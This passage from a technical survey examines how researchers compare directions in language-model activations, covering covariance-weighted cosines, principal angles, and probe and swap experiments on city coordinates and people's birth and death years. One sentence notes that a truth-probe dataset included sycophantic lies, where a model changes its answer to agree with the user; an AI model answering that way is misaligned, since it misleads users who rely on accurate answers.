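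Park and colleagues also multiplied the male⇒female direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ and added the result to the final vector for a text. This made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the odds of "King" against "king". The unchanged odds follow from the directions being orthogonal, so they aren't separate evidence of orthogonality. The change in the log-odds of "King" against "king" is proportional to the causal inner product of the male⇒female direction with the difference between those two words' output vectors, which is 0 if the two are orthogonal. Orthogonal directions are therefore useful for editing, whether or not training made them orthogonal. But the method covers only the output end of the model, and Park and colleagues leave the middle layers, where most tests of city attributes take place, to future work.

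An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys. Stretching the keys along one direction and shrinking the queries along it to match leaves the result the same but can change the cosines between keys. Yao and colleagues point out that these cosines are therefore not a property of what the model computes. This rescaling doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines there. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one trained network are a fact about that network, but a more general claim would need the same angles to appear across several training runs.

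### Weighting the cosine by the data

Another inner product predicts probe behavior better. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in Llama-3.3-70B. They used several kinds of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds, and tested each probe on the other kinds. They also included sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

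The ordinary cosine between two probe vectors was close to 0 for most pairs. It was close to 0 both for pairs that transferred almost perfectly, such as definitions to empirical facts (0.99), and for pairs that barely transferred, such as sycophancy to definitions (0.60). Ying and colleagues then weighted the cosine by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the test data:

cos_Σ(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ × *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂)

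Across pairs of datasets, this number accounted for 98% of the variation (R²) in how well the probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%.

The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than about 100 directions, and a probe can have large weights in the other directions with little effect on its output. For example, suppose two-dimensional data have a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The probe vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but their cosine weighted by the data's covariance is 0.998, because both probes' outputs depend almost entirely on the first coordinate.

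Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the relationship between weighted cosine and AUROC is nearly linear. Let *s* be the gap between a probe's average outputs for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the outputs in each class follow a normal distribution and the classes are equally common, the AUROC is Φ(*s*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the best possible probe separates the classes very well, the weighted cosine with that probe is close to *s*/√(4 + *s*²). Both expressions flatten out in nearly the same way as *s* grows. For *s* = 1, 2 and 3, the weighted cosines are 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83, and the AUROCs are 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98.

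The law also held across more models, layers and topics, with an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for the ordinary cosine. It fit less well for probes based on the difference between class averages, where R² was 0.79, so it may not apply to the covariance directions that many studies of attributes use.

The covariance-weighted cosine between two probe directions is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' outputs, so it may not be the right measure of how close two attributes are. Apart from a constant, a probe's output for an activation *x* is *w*·*x*. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the two outputs have covariance *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ and variances *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ and *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the weighted cosine.

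The weighted cosine is a reasonable predictor of transfer, because two probes that give similar outputs on a dataset will perform similarly on it. But it does not measure whether a model separates two attributes. The earlier probe vectors (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) read age and size exactly, so their weighted cosine is the correlation between age and size among the sampled cities. If that correlation is 0.9, the weighted cosine is 0.9, regardless of how the model arranges the two attributes.

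Agreement between probes also doesn't show which direction the model uses. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues looked for a general truth direction that works for all kinds of statement, and for narrow ones that each work for only one kind. They added these directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it answered factual questions. Most of the narrow directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer, but the general one slightly reduced it, even though it was good at detecting truth.

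Park and colleagues weight the inner product by an inverse covariance, but comparing the truth probes requires the covariance itself, because probe vectors read from the activations while representation vectors write to them. Yao and colleagues note that when a matrix *A* changes the coordinates of the activations, representation vectors change by *A* and probe vectors by its inverse transpose. Under whitening, the product of two representation vectors therefore becomes *a*₁ᵀΣ⁻¹*a*₂, and the product of two probe vectors becomes *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂. Using the wrong weighting would exaggerate the dimensions that should be discounted.

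### How high is high?

Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. In Llama-2-7B's residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

Garg and colleagues use a bound that applies to random directions whose coordinates are each equally likely to be plus or minus. For a billion such directions in 4,096 dimensions, it gives a probability of about 99% that every pair has a cosine between −0.15 and 0.15. Two attribute directions can therefore be nearly orthogonal by chance, so a cosine of 0.05 between them is not evidence that training separated them.

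The 1/√*d* baseline assumes that directions are equally likely to point anywhere, which isn't true of fitted directions. A covariance direction is a weighted sum of activations, so it lies mostly in the dimensions along which the activations vary. If they varied equally along 100 dimensions and not at all along the others, two covariance directions for randomly shuffled labels would typically have a cosine of about ±0.1. Refitting the directions on shuffled labels and measuring their cosines therefore gives a better baseline than 1/√*d*.

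Comparing subspaces of several dimensions requires principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between two vectors that are orthogonal to those already chosen from their own subspaces. If the columns of *U* and *V* are orthogonal unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of *U*ᵀ*V*. One cosine near 1 means the subspaces nearly share a direction, even if all the other cosines are 0.

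With random subspaces, these cosines can be surprisingly large. Let both have *k* of the *d* dimensions and let α = *k*/*d*. A random unit vector has, on average, a share α of its squared length inside a given subspace, so a typical cosine is about √α. The largest principal cosine comes from the best match among all the vectors in both subspaces. For large spaces and α up to one half, a standard result on random matrices puts it near

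2√(α(1 − α))

If φ is the angle whose sine is √α, the formula equals sin 2φ. Geometrically, a typical vector in one subspace leans towards the other by φ, and the best-aligned vector leans by 2φ.

| Dimensions of each subspace, out of 4,096 | Typical cosine, √α | Largest principal cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 128 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 512 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 2,048 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

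Huang and colleagues tried these subspace sizes for MDAS. If a country subspace and a continent subspace with 512 dimensions each had a largest principal cosine of 0.6, they would be no closer than two random subspaces of that size. With 2,048 dimensions each, two random subspaces contain practically identical directions, one in each subspace. If two subspaces each have *k* dimensions, and *k* is more than half of the residual stream's *d* dimensions, they must share at least 2*k* − *d* dimensions.

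Noise in the estimates also limits how high a cosine can be. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five probe directions for the same behaviour and gives the usual interpretation, that a cosine near 1 means two methods found the same direction and a value well below 1 means the directions are genuinely different. But two methods can find different directions without the model having two. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the covariance direction for the first attribute is (1, 0.5) and the noise-free regression probe is (1, 0), so their cosine is 0.89 even though both came from one attribute in one model.

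Too few examples can lower a cosine much further. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, estimated directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, from stories that a language model had written about each. They calculated each direction twice from separate stories and compared the results:

| Stories for each side of a pair | Typical cosine between two estimates of the same direction |
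| --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | 0.994–0.995 |

With just 8 stories per side, the directions classified new stories well across three models (median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93). So an accurate probe's direction may still be too unstable to compare with another.

Researchers can correct for this noise roughly. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the cosines between two independent estimates of each direction (the split-half reliability). If the noise in one direction is unrelated to the noise in the other, then

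observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(*r*₁*r*₂)

If the estimates of both directions have a reliability of 0.43, noise would reduce a true cosine of 0.8 to an observed 0.34. But studies of entities usually fit both attributes to the same cities or people. If the attributes are correlated, the noise in the two estimates is also correlated, which can raise the observed cosine instead. Fitting each attribute on a separate half of the entities avoids this correlated noise.

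### What each result licenses

A high cosine between two reliable covariance directions supports a conclusion about the model only after accounting for the correlation between the attributes. Suppose the cosine is 0.75 and the attributes correlate at 0.6. If the model's representation vectors for the attributes were orthogonal and equally strong, the covariance directions would have a cosine of 2 × 0.6/(1 + 0.36) = 0.88. The observed cosine is lower, which would imply a cosine of about −0.39 between the representation vectors. The model would then be writing the attributes in partly opposite directions, even though the covariance directions overlap strongly. This calculation assumes that no other correlated attribute is involved. An observed cosine clearly above 0.88 would be evidence that the representation vectors do overlap.

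Two attributes can be separable even when their directions overlap. At a cosine of 0.8, a probe can still read either attribute, and an edit can change one without changing the other, though not by simply swapping the component along a single direction.

A high cosine between two probe vectors predicts that moving the activations along one vector will also change the other probe's output, but it doesn't show how the model writes either attribute. A high covariance-weighted cosine means that the two probes give similar outputs for entities like those in the sample. For attributes such as birth year and death year, this similarity may be due to the limits of human lifespans rather than to how the model represents the attributes.

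How much a low cosine shows depends on the reliability of the two direction estimates and the correlation between the attributes. With 8 examples per side, it shows little. If the estimates are stable and the attributes are nearly uncorrelated, a cosine within the range for shuffled labels shows that the two directions overlap no more than unrelated ones would. Swapping the component along one direction will then leave the component along the other almost unchanged. This result applies only to the directions compared. If each attribute occupies a plane, the two leading directions can be orthogonal while the planes share a line. As with any geometric result, one still has to check the model's answers.

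## Latitude and longitude

Latitude and longitude are a useful pair to test because neither coordinate determines the other, whereas country determines continent. Probes recover both accurately from a place's name, but in swap experiments, this pair was one of the hardest to separate.

### Probing for a map

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then fitted a ridge regression at every layer. If A is the matrix of activations, with one row per place, and Y is a table with one column for latitude and one for longitude, the probe's weights are

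W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. On held-out places, the probe accounted for 88% of the variation in the coordinates (an R² of 0.88) in Llama-2-7B and 91% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised R² by no more than 0.02. Accuracy rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It was much lower for places within New York City, where even the largest model reached only 0.36.

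Fitting latitude and longitude jointly gives the same two probe vectors as fitting them separately with the same λ, because each column of W depends only on the matching column of Y. The joint fit therefore provides no evidence about whether the model represents the two coordinates separately.

The formula also fits rotated axes as well as it fits north–south and east–west ones. Suppose we replace the two targets with a north-east coordinate, (latitude + longitude)/√2, and a south-east one, (longitude − latitude)/√2. The new probe vectors are the same mixtures of the old ones, and the total squared error is unchanged. A probe like this can therefore recover a map but can't show which axes the model uses.

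Gurnee and Tegmark raise a more basic problem, which is that the map could come from the probe's training labels while the model represents only countries. If the model has a separate direction for each country, a probe can add these directions together, weighting each by its country's latitude. It would then place every city at the centre of its country.

Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probes' training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing scores 0.5. In the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map,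 because features for regions that don't follow country borders could produce the same result.

They also found single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe vector. These neurons' responses track the locations of both cities and natural landmarks. This is better evidence that the model itself uses location than a probe alone provides, though such a neuron may still be responding to broad regions.

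### How much of the map is country

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) predicted the same coordinates without a language model. It used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with. Averaged over the words in a place's name, these vectors predicted the coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Similar vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, one per place, reached 0.79, about the same as Pythia-2.8B. Llama-2-7B reached about 0.90 on the same places.

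The clues to longitude in static word vectors can be indirect. In one set of vectors, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while the names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". A direction that predicts longitude may therefore encode something else that happens to vary from east to west.

Information about countries is one of the main sources of the probe's accuracy. Barenholtz removed the 20 dimensions that best capture country names from one set of static vectors and refitted the probe. R² for latitude fell by 0.095, from 0.47, about three times the drop after removing matched random words. R² for longitude fell by 0.091, from 0.53, compared with 0.055 for random words. Removing climate words affected latitude less than removing country names did, and affected longitude no more than removing random words did. The latitude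 and longitude predictions therefore rely on partly different information, but both kept most of their R² after each removal.

Predicting a place's coordinates as the average for its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Predicting them from Llama-2-7B's activations gives 0.88 for each. When Barenholtz removed everything that a linear map could predict from the country, R² fell to 0.01 or less.

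Most of that drop is an arithmetic consequence of the removal, so it isn't decisive. The removal gives all countries essentially the same average activation, so a linear probe can no longer tell their average positions apart and can predict only the 3% or 4% of the variation that lies within countries. The same thing would happen in a model that stored exact coordinates and had no features for countries.

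A new probe on the remaining activations still ordered places within their countries, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Llama-2-7B therefore represents something about position beyond the country. But when Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, the probes failed to generalize to it, doing worse than guessing the average position every time.

### A globe as well as an atlas

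A blog post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, repeated the probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three targets, which give a place's position on a sphere:

x = cos(latitude) × cos(longitude)

y = cos(latitude) × sin(longitude)

z = sin(latitude)

On held-out places, the predicted point was on average 535 miles from the true one, measured in a straight line through the Earth.

Since this probe works, the activations must contain more than latitude and longitude, each stored along its own direction. x is highest at the Greenwich meridian and falls towards both east and west, and no weighted sum of latitude and longitude can produce that pattern.

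However, they do not necessarily contain a globe. If they have a direction for each country, a linear probe can read any quantity that is roughly constant within countries, including x, y and z. The post also dropped about 7,000 places whose country the model could not name, so the probe could rely on country for the rest.

The success of ordinary longitude probes doesn't rule out a globe either. Most places lie in the Americas, in Europe and Africa, or in Asia, and a linear function of x and y can fit the longitudes of three such clusters almost perfectly. If places were spread evenly around one circle of latitude, a linear function could account for only about 61% of the variation in longitude.

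Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) found another hint that longitude may form a loop in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*. They studied the output vectors of embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. To get an axis, they subtracted the vectors of a few places at one extreme from those at the other. Projections onto these axes had a correlation of 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. They also used the same method on cities from Tokyo eastwards across the Pacific to Manhattan, a route on which longitude jumps from 180 to −180. The projections had a correlation of 0.93 with the cities' eastward order. But each text in this test included the country's name, so the order of the countries could account for much of the result.

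### Swapping one coordinate

To show leaks between particular attributes in the RAVEL test, Huang and colleagues drew one heat map for DAS and one for MDAS. The columns are the six attributes whose subspaces they swapped, and the rows are the six attributes they then asked about. Each cell shows the share of swaps after which the model answered with the source city's value. The diagonal therefore contains the usual Cause scores, and each of the other 30 cells measures a leak from one attribute into another.

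Under DAS, swapping the subspace for latitude or longitude also changes the other coordinate. The same is true of country and language. MDAS reduces these side effects, but Huang and colleagues conclude that it still cannot isolate the attributes in either pair. Under DAS, swapping any other attribute, including language, also tends to change the continent, but MDAS can separate language from continent.

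Huang and colleagues also describe all the off-diagonal scores for MDAS as small, so the remaining leak between latitude and longitude must be larger than most of the others but much smaller than a full transfer. The leak is unlikely to be specific to one method, because all five methods that used labels, including adversarial probing, had difficulty separating the same pairs.

The average Isolation score (Iso) can hide interference between latitude and longitude. Under MDAS, latitude has an Iso of 91.4, and longitude has the highest Iso of the six city attributes, at 93.1. But Iso is an average over the five other attributes, so latitude's 8.6-point shortfall adds up to 5 × 8.6 = 43 points. If the four attributes besides latitude and longitude were perfectly preserved, a latitude swap could spoil the longitude answer 43% of the time, almost as often as it changes the latitude itself (Cause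 47.6).

The model also gets about 2.9% of answers wrong without any swap. The last column of the table assumes that four of the attributes have only this usual error rate:

| Attribute swapped with MDAS | Cause | Iso | Most answers it could spoil for one other attribute | The same, with 2.9% errors on the other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latitude | 47.6 | 91.4 | 43% | 31% |
| Longitude | 46.0 | 93.1 | 35% | 23% |
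| Language | 51.7 | 86.4 | 68% | 56% |
| Country | 65.6 | 82.7 | 87% | 75% |

These are upper limits, not estimates. An edit can also spoil an answer without changing it to the source city's. If an edit moves Paris's longitude 5% of the way to Tokyo's, the answer changes from 2 to about 9, which is wrong for both cities. The same shift towards Asia would probably leave the answer "Europe" unchanged. Iso is therefore a stricter test for numbers than for names. The heat maps, by contrast, count only answers that match the source city.

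As with the other attributes, isolation made the swaps less effective. The Cause score fell from 63.2 with DAS to 47.6 for latitude, and from 56.6 to 46.0 for longitude.

Later work provides little evidence about this pair. *MIB* omits the coordinates, and Li and colleagues included them only among the attributes to preserve. The closest result to a replication is that HyperDAS's vectors for latitude and longitude are similar.

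### Why correlation is a poor explanation

Attributes that are closely related in the world might be hard to separate. Huang and colleagues chose attributes that are related in several different ways. They describe latitude and longitude as less correlated than country and continent or country and time zone, but as having "identical output spaces", since both answers are numbers.

In the heat maps, closely related attributes aren't always harder to separate. MDAS can separate language and continent even though they are closely related, since a city where people speak Japanese is almost certainly in Asia. But it can't fully separate latitude and longitude, which are only weakly related.

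Huang and colleagues describe the relation for the dataset in general, but it may differ among the 800 cities in the test. Also, one worked example in the prompts gives Rio de Janeiro's latitude as 23, without the minus sign for the southern hemisphere. If the model copied that format, many southern cities would have failed the accuracy filter.

Attributes can also be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, four cities in the north, south, east and west could have (latitude, longitude) equal to (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The correlation is zero, but a city with latitude 1 must have longitude 0.

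In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. They give the latitude and longitude of places as an example of independent parts. To measure how close a feature comes to splitting into independent parts, they try every rotation and take the lowest mutual information between the two parts. For the circle of weekdays in GPT-2, this minimum is 0.95 bits, so the circle doesn't split well. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most GPT-2 features score below 0.2.

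For the four cities, latitude and longitude share 1 bit of information. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each city has a different combination of signs on the new axes, and the two new coordinates are independent. By this definition the feature is reducible, but into the diagonals rather than latitude and longitude. So even if a model's place feature is reducible, latitude and longitude might not be its parts. The definition also concerns how the feature's values are distributed, not which directions later layers read.

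### Three possible explanations

The model may represent a place's position as one feature, a map whose axes don't match latitude and longitude. This would cause a leak only if the map were curved, or skewed like the earlier example of a city's age and size. If the map is flat and its north–south and east–west directions are at right angles, MDAS can find those two directions however the map is turned.

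If the model stores locations as points on a globe, swapping the longitude could also change the latitude. Suppose it stores x, y and z along three orthogonal directions, with z running from pole to pole. Giving Paris Tokyo's longitude would then mean replacing Paris's x and y with Tokyo's. Tokyo is closer to the equator, so its x and y are larger overall, and the edited point lies outside the sphere. If a later layer reads the latitude as an angle above the equator, it gets 43 degrees, whereas Paris is at 49 and Tokyo at 36. This happens even though the two subspaces are orthogonal. Swapping z alone would leave the longitude unchanged, so this account predicts that only longitude swaps affect the other attribute. With DAS, swapping either attribute affected the other, which a globe of this kind doesn't explain by itself.

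Many RAVEL prompts start with a worked example about another city's latitude or longitude, so the context already shows which coordinate is needed when the model processes "Paris". The model might write either 49 (the latitude) or 2 (the longitude) into the same few directions, which would hold whatever number comes next.

Swapping those directions would transfer the number that answers the source prompt. If the source is a prompt for Tokyo's latitude, the model might give Paris's longitude as 36. Iso would fall, but this would not show up in the heat map as a leak, because 36 is not Tokyo's longitude. If the source is a prompt for Tokyo's longitude, the model might answer 140, which would show up as a leak. This explanation fits the observation that the two attributes have the same kind of answer. But it works only if the source text is a prompt for a number, and some of RAVEL's source texts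 are ordinary Wikipedia sentences.

Later layers may identify the country or the city and then recall both coordinates from it. This is plausible because country explains a large share of the map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a similar arrangement in a model trained on taxi routes through Manhattan instead of text. The model has a direction for each of 4,516 intersections, and these directions also reflect the street layout. When they moved the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its goal, the model's next move usually took the taxi to the goal in at least one test route. In such a model, a place's identity and its position on the map are hard to tell apart.

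The main evidence against this explanation is that swapping the latitude under MDAS leaves most answers about country, continent, language and time zone unchanged. If the swap had replaced the whole identity of the city, those answers would have changed too. The model could still have a second representation of the country that it uses only to find coordinates.

Clean swaps are also possible if the model stores countries. Suppose it has an orthogonal direction for each of RAVEL's 158 countries, and a city has the value 1 along its own country's direction and 0 along the rest. A later layer computes latitude as a weighted sum of these values, where each country's weight is its latitude minus the average. If the standard deviation of those latitudes is 25 degrees, a swap that changes the latitude by 10 degrees typically shifts each country's value by about 10 × 25 / (158 × 25²) = 0.0025. The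 model would still name the right country. The longitude would also stay the same if the two coordinates were uncorrelated across countries.

Retrieving coordinates through the country therefore produces a leak only if the lookup is non-linear, for example if the model first selects one country and then retrieves its coordinates. The example also shows that a perfect latitude swap would not prove that the model has a map.

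### How to tell them apart

The three explanations make different predictions about attributes that RAVEL doesn't include. An experimenter could train one subspace to change both coordinates while preserving the country, continent, language and time zone. Afterwards, the experimenter would ask new questions that played no part in the training:

| Test | One place feature | Shared place for numbers | Retrieval through country or city |
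| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask which ocean is nearest | Changes | Stays | Changes |
| Ask for the year the city was founded | Stays | Becomes wrong | Changes if the city is looked up |
| Ask for the city's main football club | Stays | Stays | Changes if the city is looked up |
| Swap between two cities in one country | Coordinates change | Coordinates change | Coordinates stay if only the country is looked up |
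| Use a source text that asks for no number | Coordinates change | Coordinates stay | Coordinates change |

The questions about the ocean and the founding year are the most useful pair. A place feature should affect the model's answer about the ocean but not the year, and a subspace shared by numbers should do the opposite. Swaps between cities in the same country help distinguish a place feature from retrieval through the country. They work best in large countries, where two cities can be far apart.

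Some of this can be tested without new training. RAVEL already uses several kinds of source text, so an experimenter could group the existing latitude and longitude swaps by what the source text asked for and examine the incorrect numbers the model produces. If the model often gives Tokyo's latitude as Paris's longitude, the two coordinates share a place where the model stores numbers. That explanation is probably wrong if the leak between coordinates is just as strong when the source text is a Wikipedia sentence.

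## Birth year, death year and start of career

Latitude and longitude are hard to separate even though they are nearly uncorrelated. The years in a person's life are strongly correlated, because people born later tend to start work later and die later. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) studied thousands of people in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found a rank correlation of 0.98 between birth year and the year a person's career started, and 0.96 between birth year and death year.

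Most studies of these attributes use partial least squares (PLS), a regression method that finds more similar directions for attributes when they are correlated. Telling whether an overlap exists in the model or was introduced by PLS therefore takes some care.

### How PLS finds directions

PLS predicts a number, such as a birth year, from activations in four steps:

1. Subtract the averages, then compute how strongly each coordinate of the activations covaries with birth year. These covariances form the first direction, *w*₁ ∝ Xᵀ*y*, where X has one row per person and *y* lists the birth years.
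2. Project each person's activation onto *w*₁, which gives one score per person.
3. Remove from every coordinate the part that this score predicts, and repeat the first two steps on what is left.
4. After *k* rounds, predict the birth year as a weighted sum of the *k* scores.

Each round yields one component. Principal component analysis (PCA) also produces a series of directions, but it chooses them to maximize variance, without using the birth years, so predicting the birth years usually takes more components.

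PLS with one component uses only the covariance direction. It becomes ordinary regression, which can correct for the tilt, when it has as many components as the data have dimensions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, adding a second component changes the probe vector from (1, 0.5) to the correct one, (1, 0). Studies of language models typically use between two and a dozen components, so their probes lie between the covariance direction and the regression solution.

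Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, applied PLS to several open models, including Llama-2-13B, whose vectors have 5,120 dimensions. They sampled 1,000 well-known entities for each property and asked questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded the vector about 30% of the way through the layers, at the last token of the name, where the model has not yet read the word "born". They trained PLS to predict the year the model answered, which isn't always the true one.

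Heinzerling and Inui predicted birth year from seven PLS components with an R² of 0.91, and four components were enough to reach 95% of that. Death year reached 0.84 with twelve components, while the elevation of places reached only 0.43. When they shuffled the labels, PLS found nothing predictive. They caution that the small number of components may be less impressive than it seems, since estimates for other models suggest that activations vary along only about 10 to 70 dimensions.

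### Does the model use these directions?

Heinzerling and Inui added a multiple α of one component's direction to the activations in five layers, at up to four tokens around the end of the name. They tried 80 values of α, covering the range seen in the training data.

Without an edit, Llama-2-13B correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. Edits along the fifth component moved the answer from 1880 to 2012 as α increased, with hardly any reversals. Edits along the first component, the direction that covaries most with birth year, changed the answer less smoothly. They moved it from 1815 to 1941, but some intermediate values of α gave 1619.

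Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared several ways of fitting a single birth-year direction at layer 8 of Llama-2-7B. They used 8,000 people born in the twentieth century, swapped the component along the direction between two people, and compared the decade the model then expected with the source person's decade. Taking square roots of their swap errors gives a typical error in decades:

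| Direction | Variation in birth year the probe leaves unexplained | Typical error after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary regression | 7% | 3.7 decades |
| Ridge regression, best penalty | 25% | 2.7 decades |
| DAS | 69% | 2.5 decades |

The error without any swap is also 3.7 decades, so the direction that reads birth year best has no useful effect on the answer. Emneby and colleagues explain this with a formula for the weight that ridge regression gives to each principal direction of the activations:

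weight = covariance with birth year / (variance along the direction + λ/*n*)

Here λ is the penalty and *n* is the number of people. Without a penalty, a direction with almost no variance can get a huge weight from a tiny chance covariance. With a very large penalty, the weights become proportional to the covariances and so give the first PLS direction. The best penalty for swaps lies between these extremes.

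These results favor PLS as a source of directions for editing, although Emneby and colleagues fitted and tested on the same people. Ordinary regression can in principle separate correlated attributes, but its direction doesn't control the answer. The directions that do control it are closer to the covariance direction, which mixes correlated attributes. Emneby and colleagues did not check whether their swaps also changed the person's death year or start of career.

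### Side effects on other years, and on towns

Heinzerling and Inui checked for side effects by editing along a direction for one property, asking the model about another, and computing the Spearman correlation between the edit strength α and the answer. This correlation compares only rankings, so it is 1 if the answer always rises with α, whether by two years or two hundred.

They report an average effect of 0.65 on the targeted property in Llama-2-7B and an average side effect of 0.53 on the others. For Llama-2-13B, the text gives 0.85 and 0.58. They suggest from these results that properties in the smaller model share a subspace for generic numeric ranges, or for "small to large", which the model converts to a specific quantity based on context. They think the larger model combines a subspace like this with others specific to one property.

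The printed results give little reason to think that the larger model separates properties better than the smaller one. In the matrix for Llama-2-13B, the nine effects on targeted properties average 0.74, not the reported 0.85, and the side effects average 0.57. Heinzerling and Inui repeat the 0.85 figure in the long version of the paper, but their conference poster has the same matrix as the published version. If the matrix is right, the gap between effect and side effect is 0.17 in the larger model and 0.13 in the smaller one.

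The individual entries are more informative than the averages. These are some of them for Llama-2-13B:

| Edited along the direction for | Birth year | Death year | Start of career | Elevation | Population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth year | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Death year | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Start of career | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
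| Elevation | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Population | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Editing along the birth-year direction changes the start of a career as consistently as it changes the birth year. One could defend this as correct reasoning, since someone born in 2012 can't have started work in 1925. Heinzerling and Inui raise the same point about death years. The same dispute arises over whether Paris should stay in Europe after an edit changes its country to Japan.

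In the bottom row, the direction fitted to the populations of places moves people's birth years (0.76) more consistently than it moves populations (0.65). Sensible inference from population to birth year can't explain this, because a town's size doesn't determine when a person was born. The sample used to fit the direction also contained no people.

### A generic number subspace?

If the model had only one subspace for all numbers, an edit to a person's birth year should affect every numeric answer about equally. Averaging the matrix entries for edits along the three person-year directions suggests something more graded:

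| Answer measured | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The targeted year | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Another of the person's years | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| The year something was founded | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Area, elevation, population, latitude or longitude | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Founding years respond almost as consistently as a person's other years, even though the edit comes from a sample of people. This would make sense if the model had a representation specific to years as well as one generic to numbers. But the matrices lack a baseline. Editing five layers and several tokens is a strong intervention, and a random vector of the same length might also push many answers steadily up or down. Without that measurement, it isn't clear how much of the 0.50 reflects a shared representation of numbers.

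Later work provides some independent support for both parts. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) studied numbers from 0 to 99 and found a 22-dimensional subspace that affects a model's numeric answers. Nine dimensions are tied to the digits the model outputs. The other 13 still encode the value, well enough to pick out an unseen number from 20 candidates 75.5% of the time. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) studied years and found a single direction that controls whether a model continues "In [year], there" in the past tense or another tense. Swapping in a value from a phrase such as "In Amsterdam, there" mostly failed to control the tense. Neither paper tested facts recalled about an entity, so it's still unclear whether the model uses the same subspaces for Popper's birth year.

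What a generic subspace would contain also matters. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) shows that a linear probe on Mistral-7B can read the logarithm of a written number, although less accurately in real scientific text (R² of 0.51) than in artificial prompts. In *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025), AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues found that the main direction of variation in Llama-2-7B spaces powers of ten roughly evenly, as a logarithm would. They did not find this compression with PLS, and they suspect that PLS and small edits pick up the order of nearby numbers but miss the overall shape.

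A purely logarithmic scale would represent birth years poorly, because the base-10 logarithms of 1800 and 2000 differ by only 0.05, while those of a town of 1,000 people and a city of 10 million differ by 4. An edit large enough to turn the town into the city would multiply a birth year by 10,000. A shared scale would work better if it were relative, with "late for a birth year" in the same place as "large for a town". Heinzerling and Inui ask whether a change of 100 years becomes a change of 100 metres in elevation or a proportionally large one. Measuring the sizes of the side effects could distinguish these possibilities, but rank correlations can't.

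### Reading one year with another year's probe

Takagi and colleagues looked for overlap without editing anything. They fitted PLS probes on 1,000 entities per attribute in two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models, then tested each probe on other attributes. The tests used 402 people with all three years on record and 777 places with an area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude.

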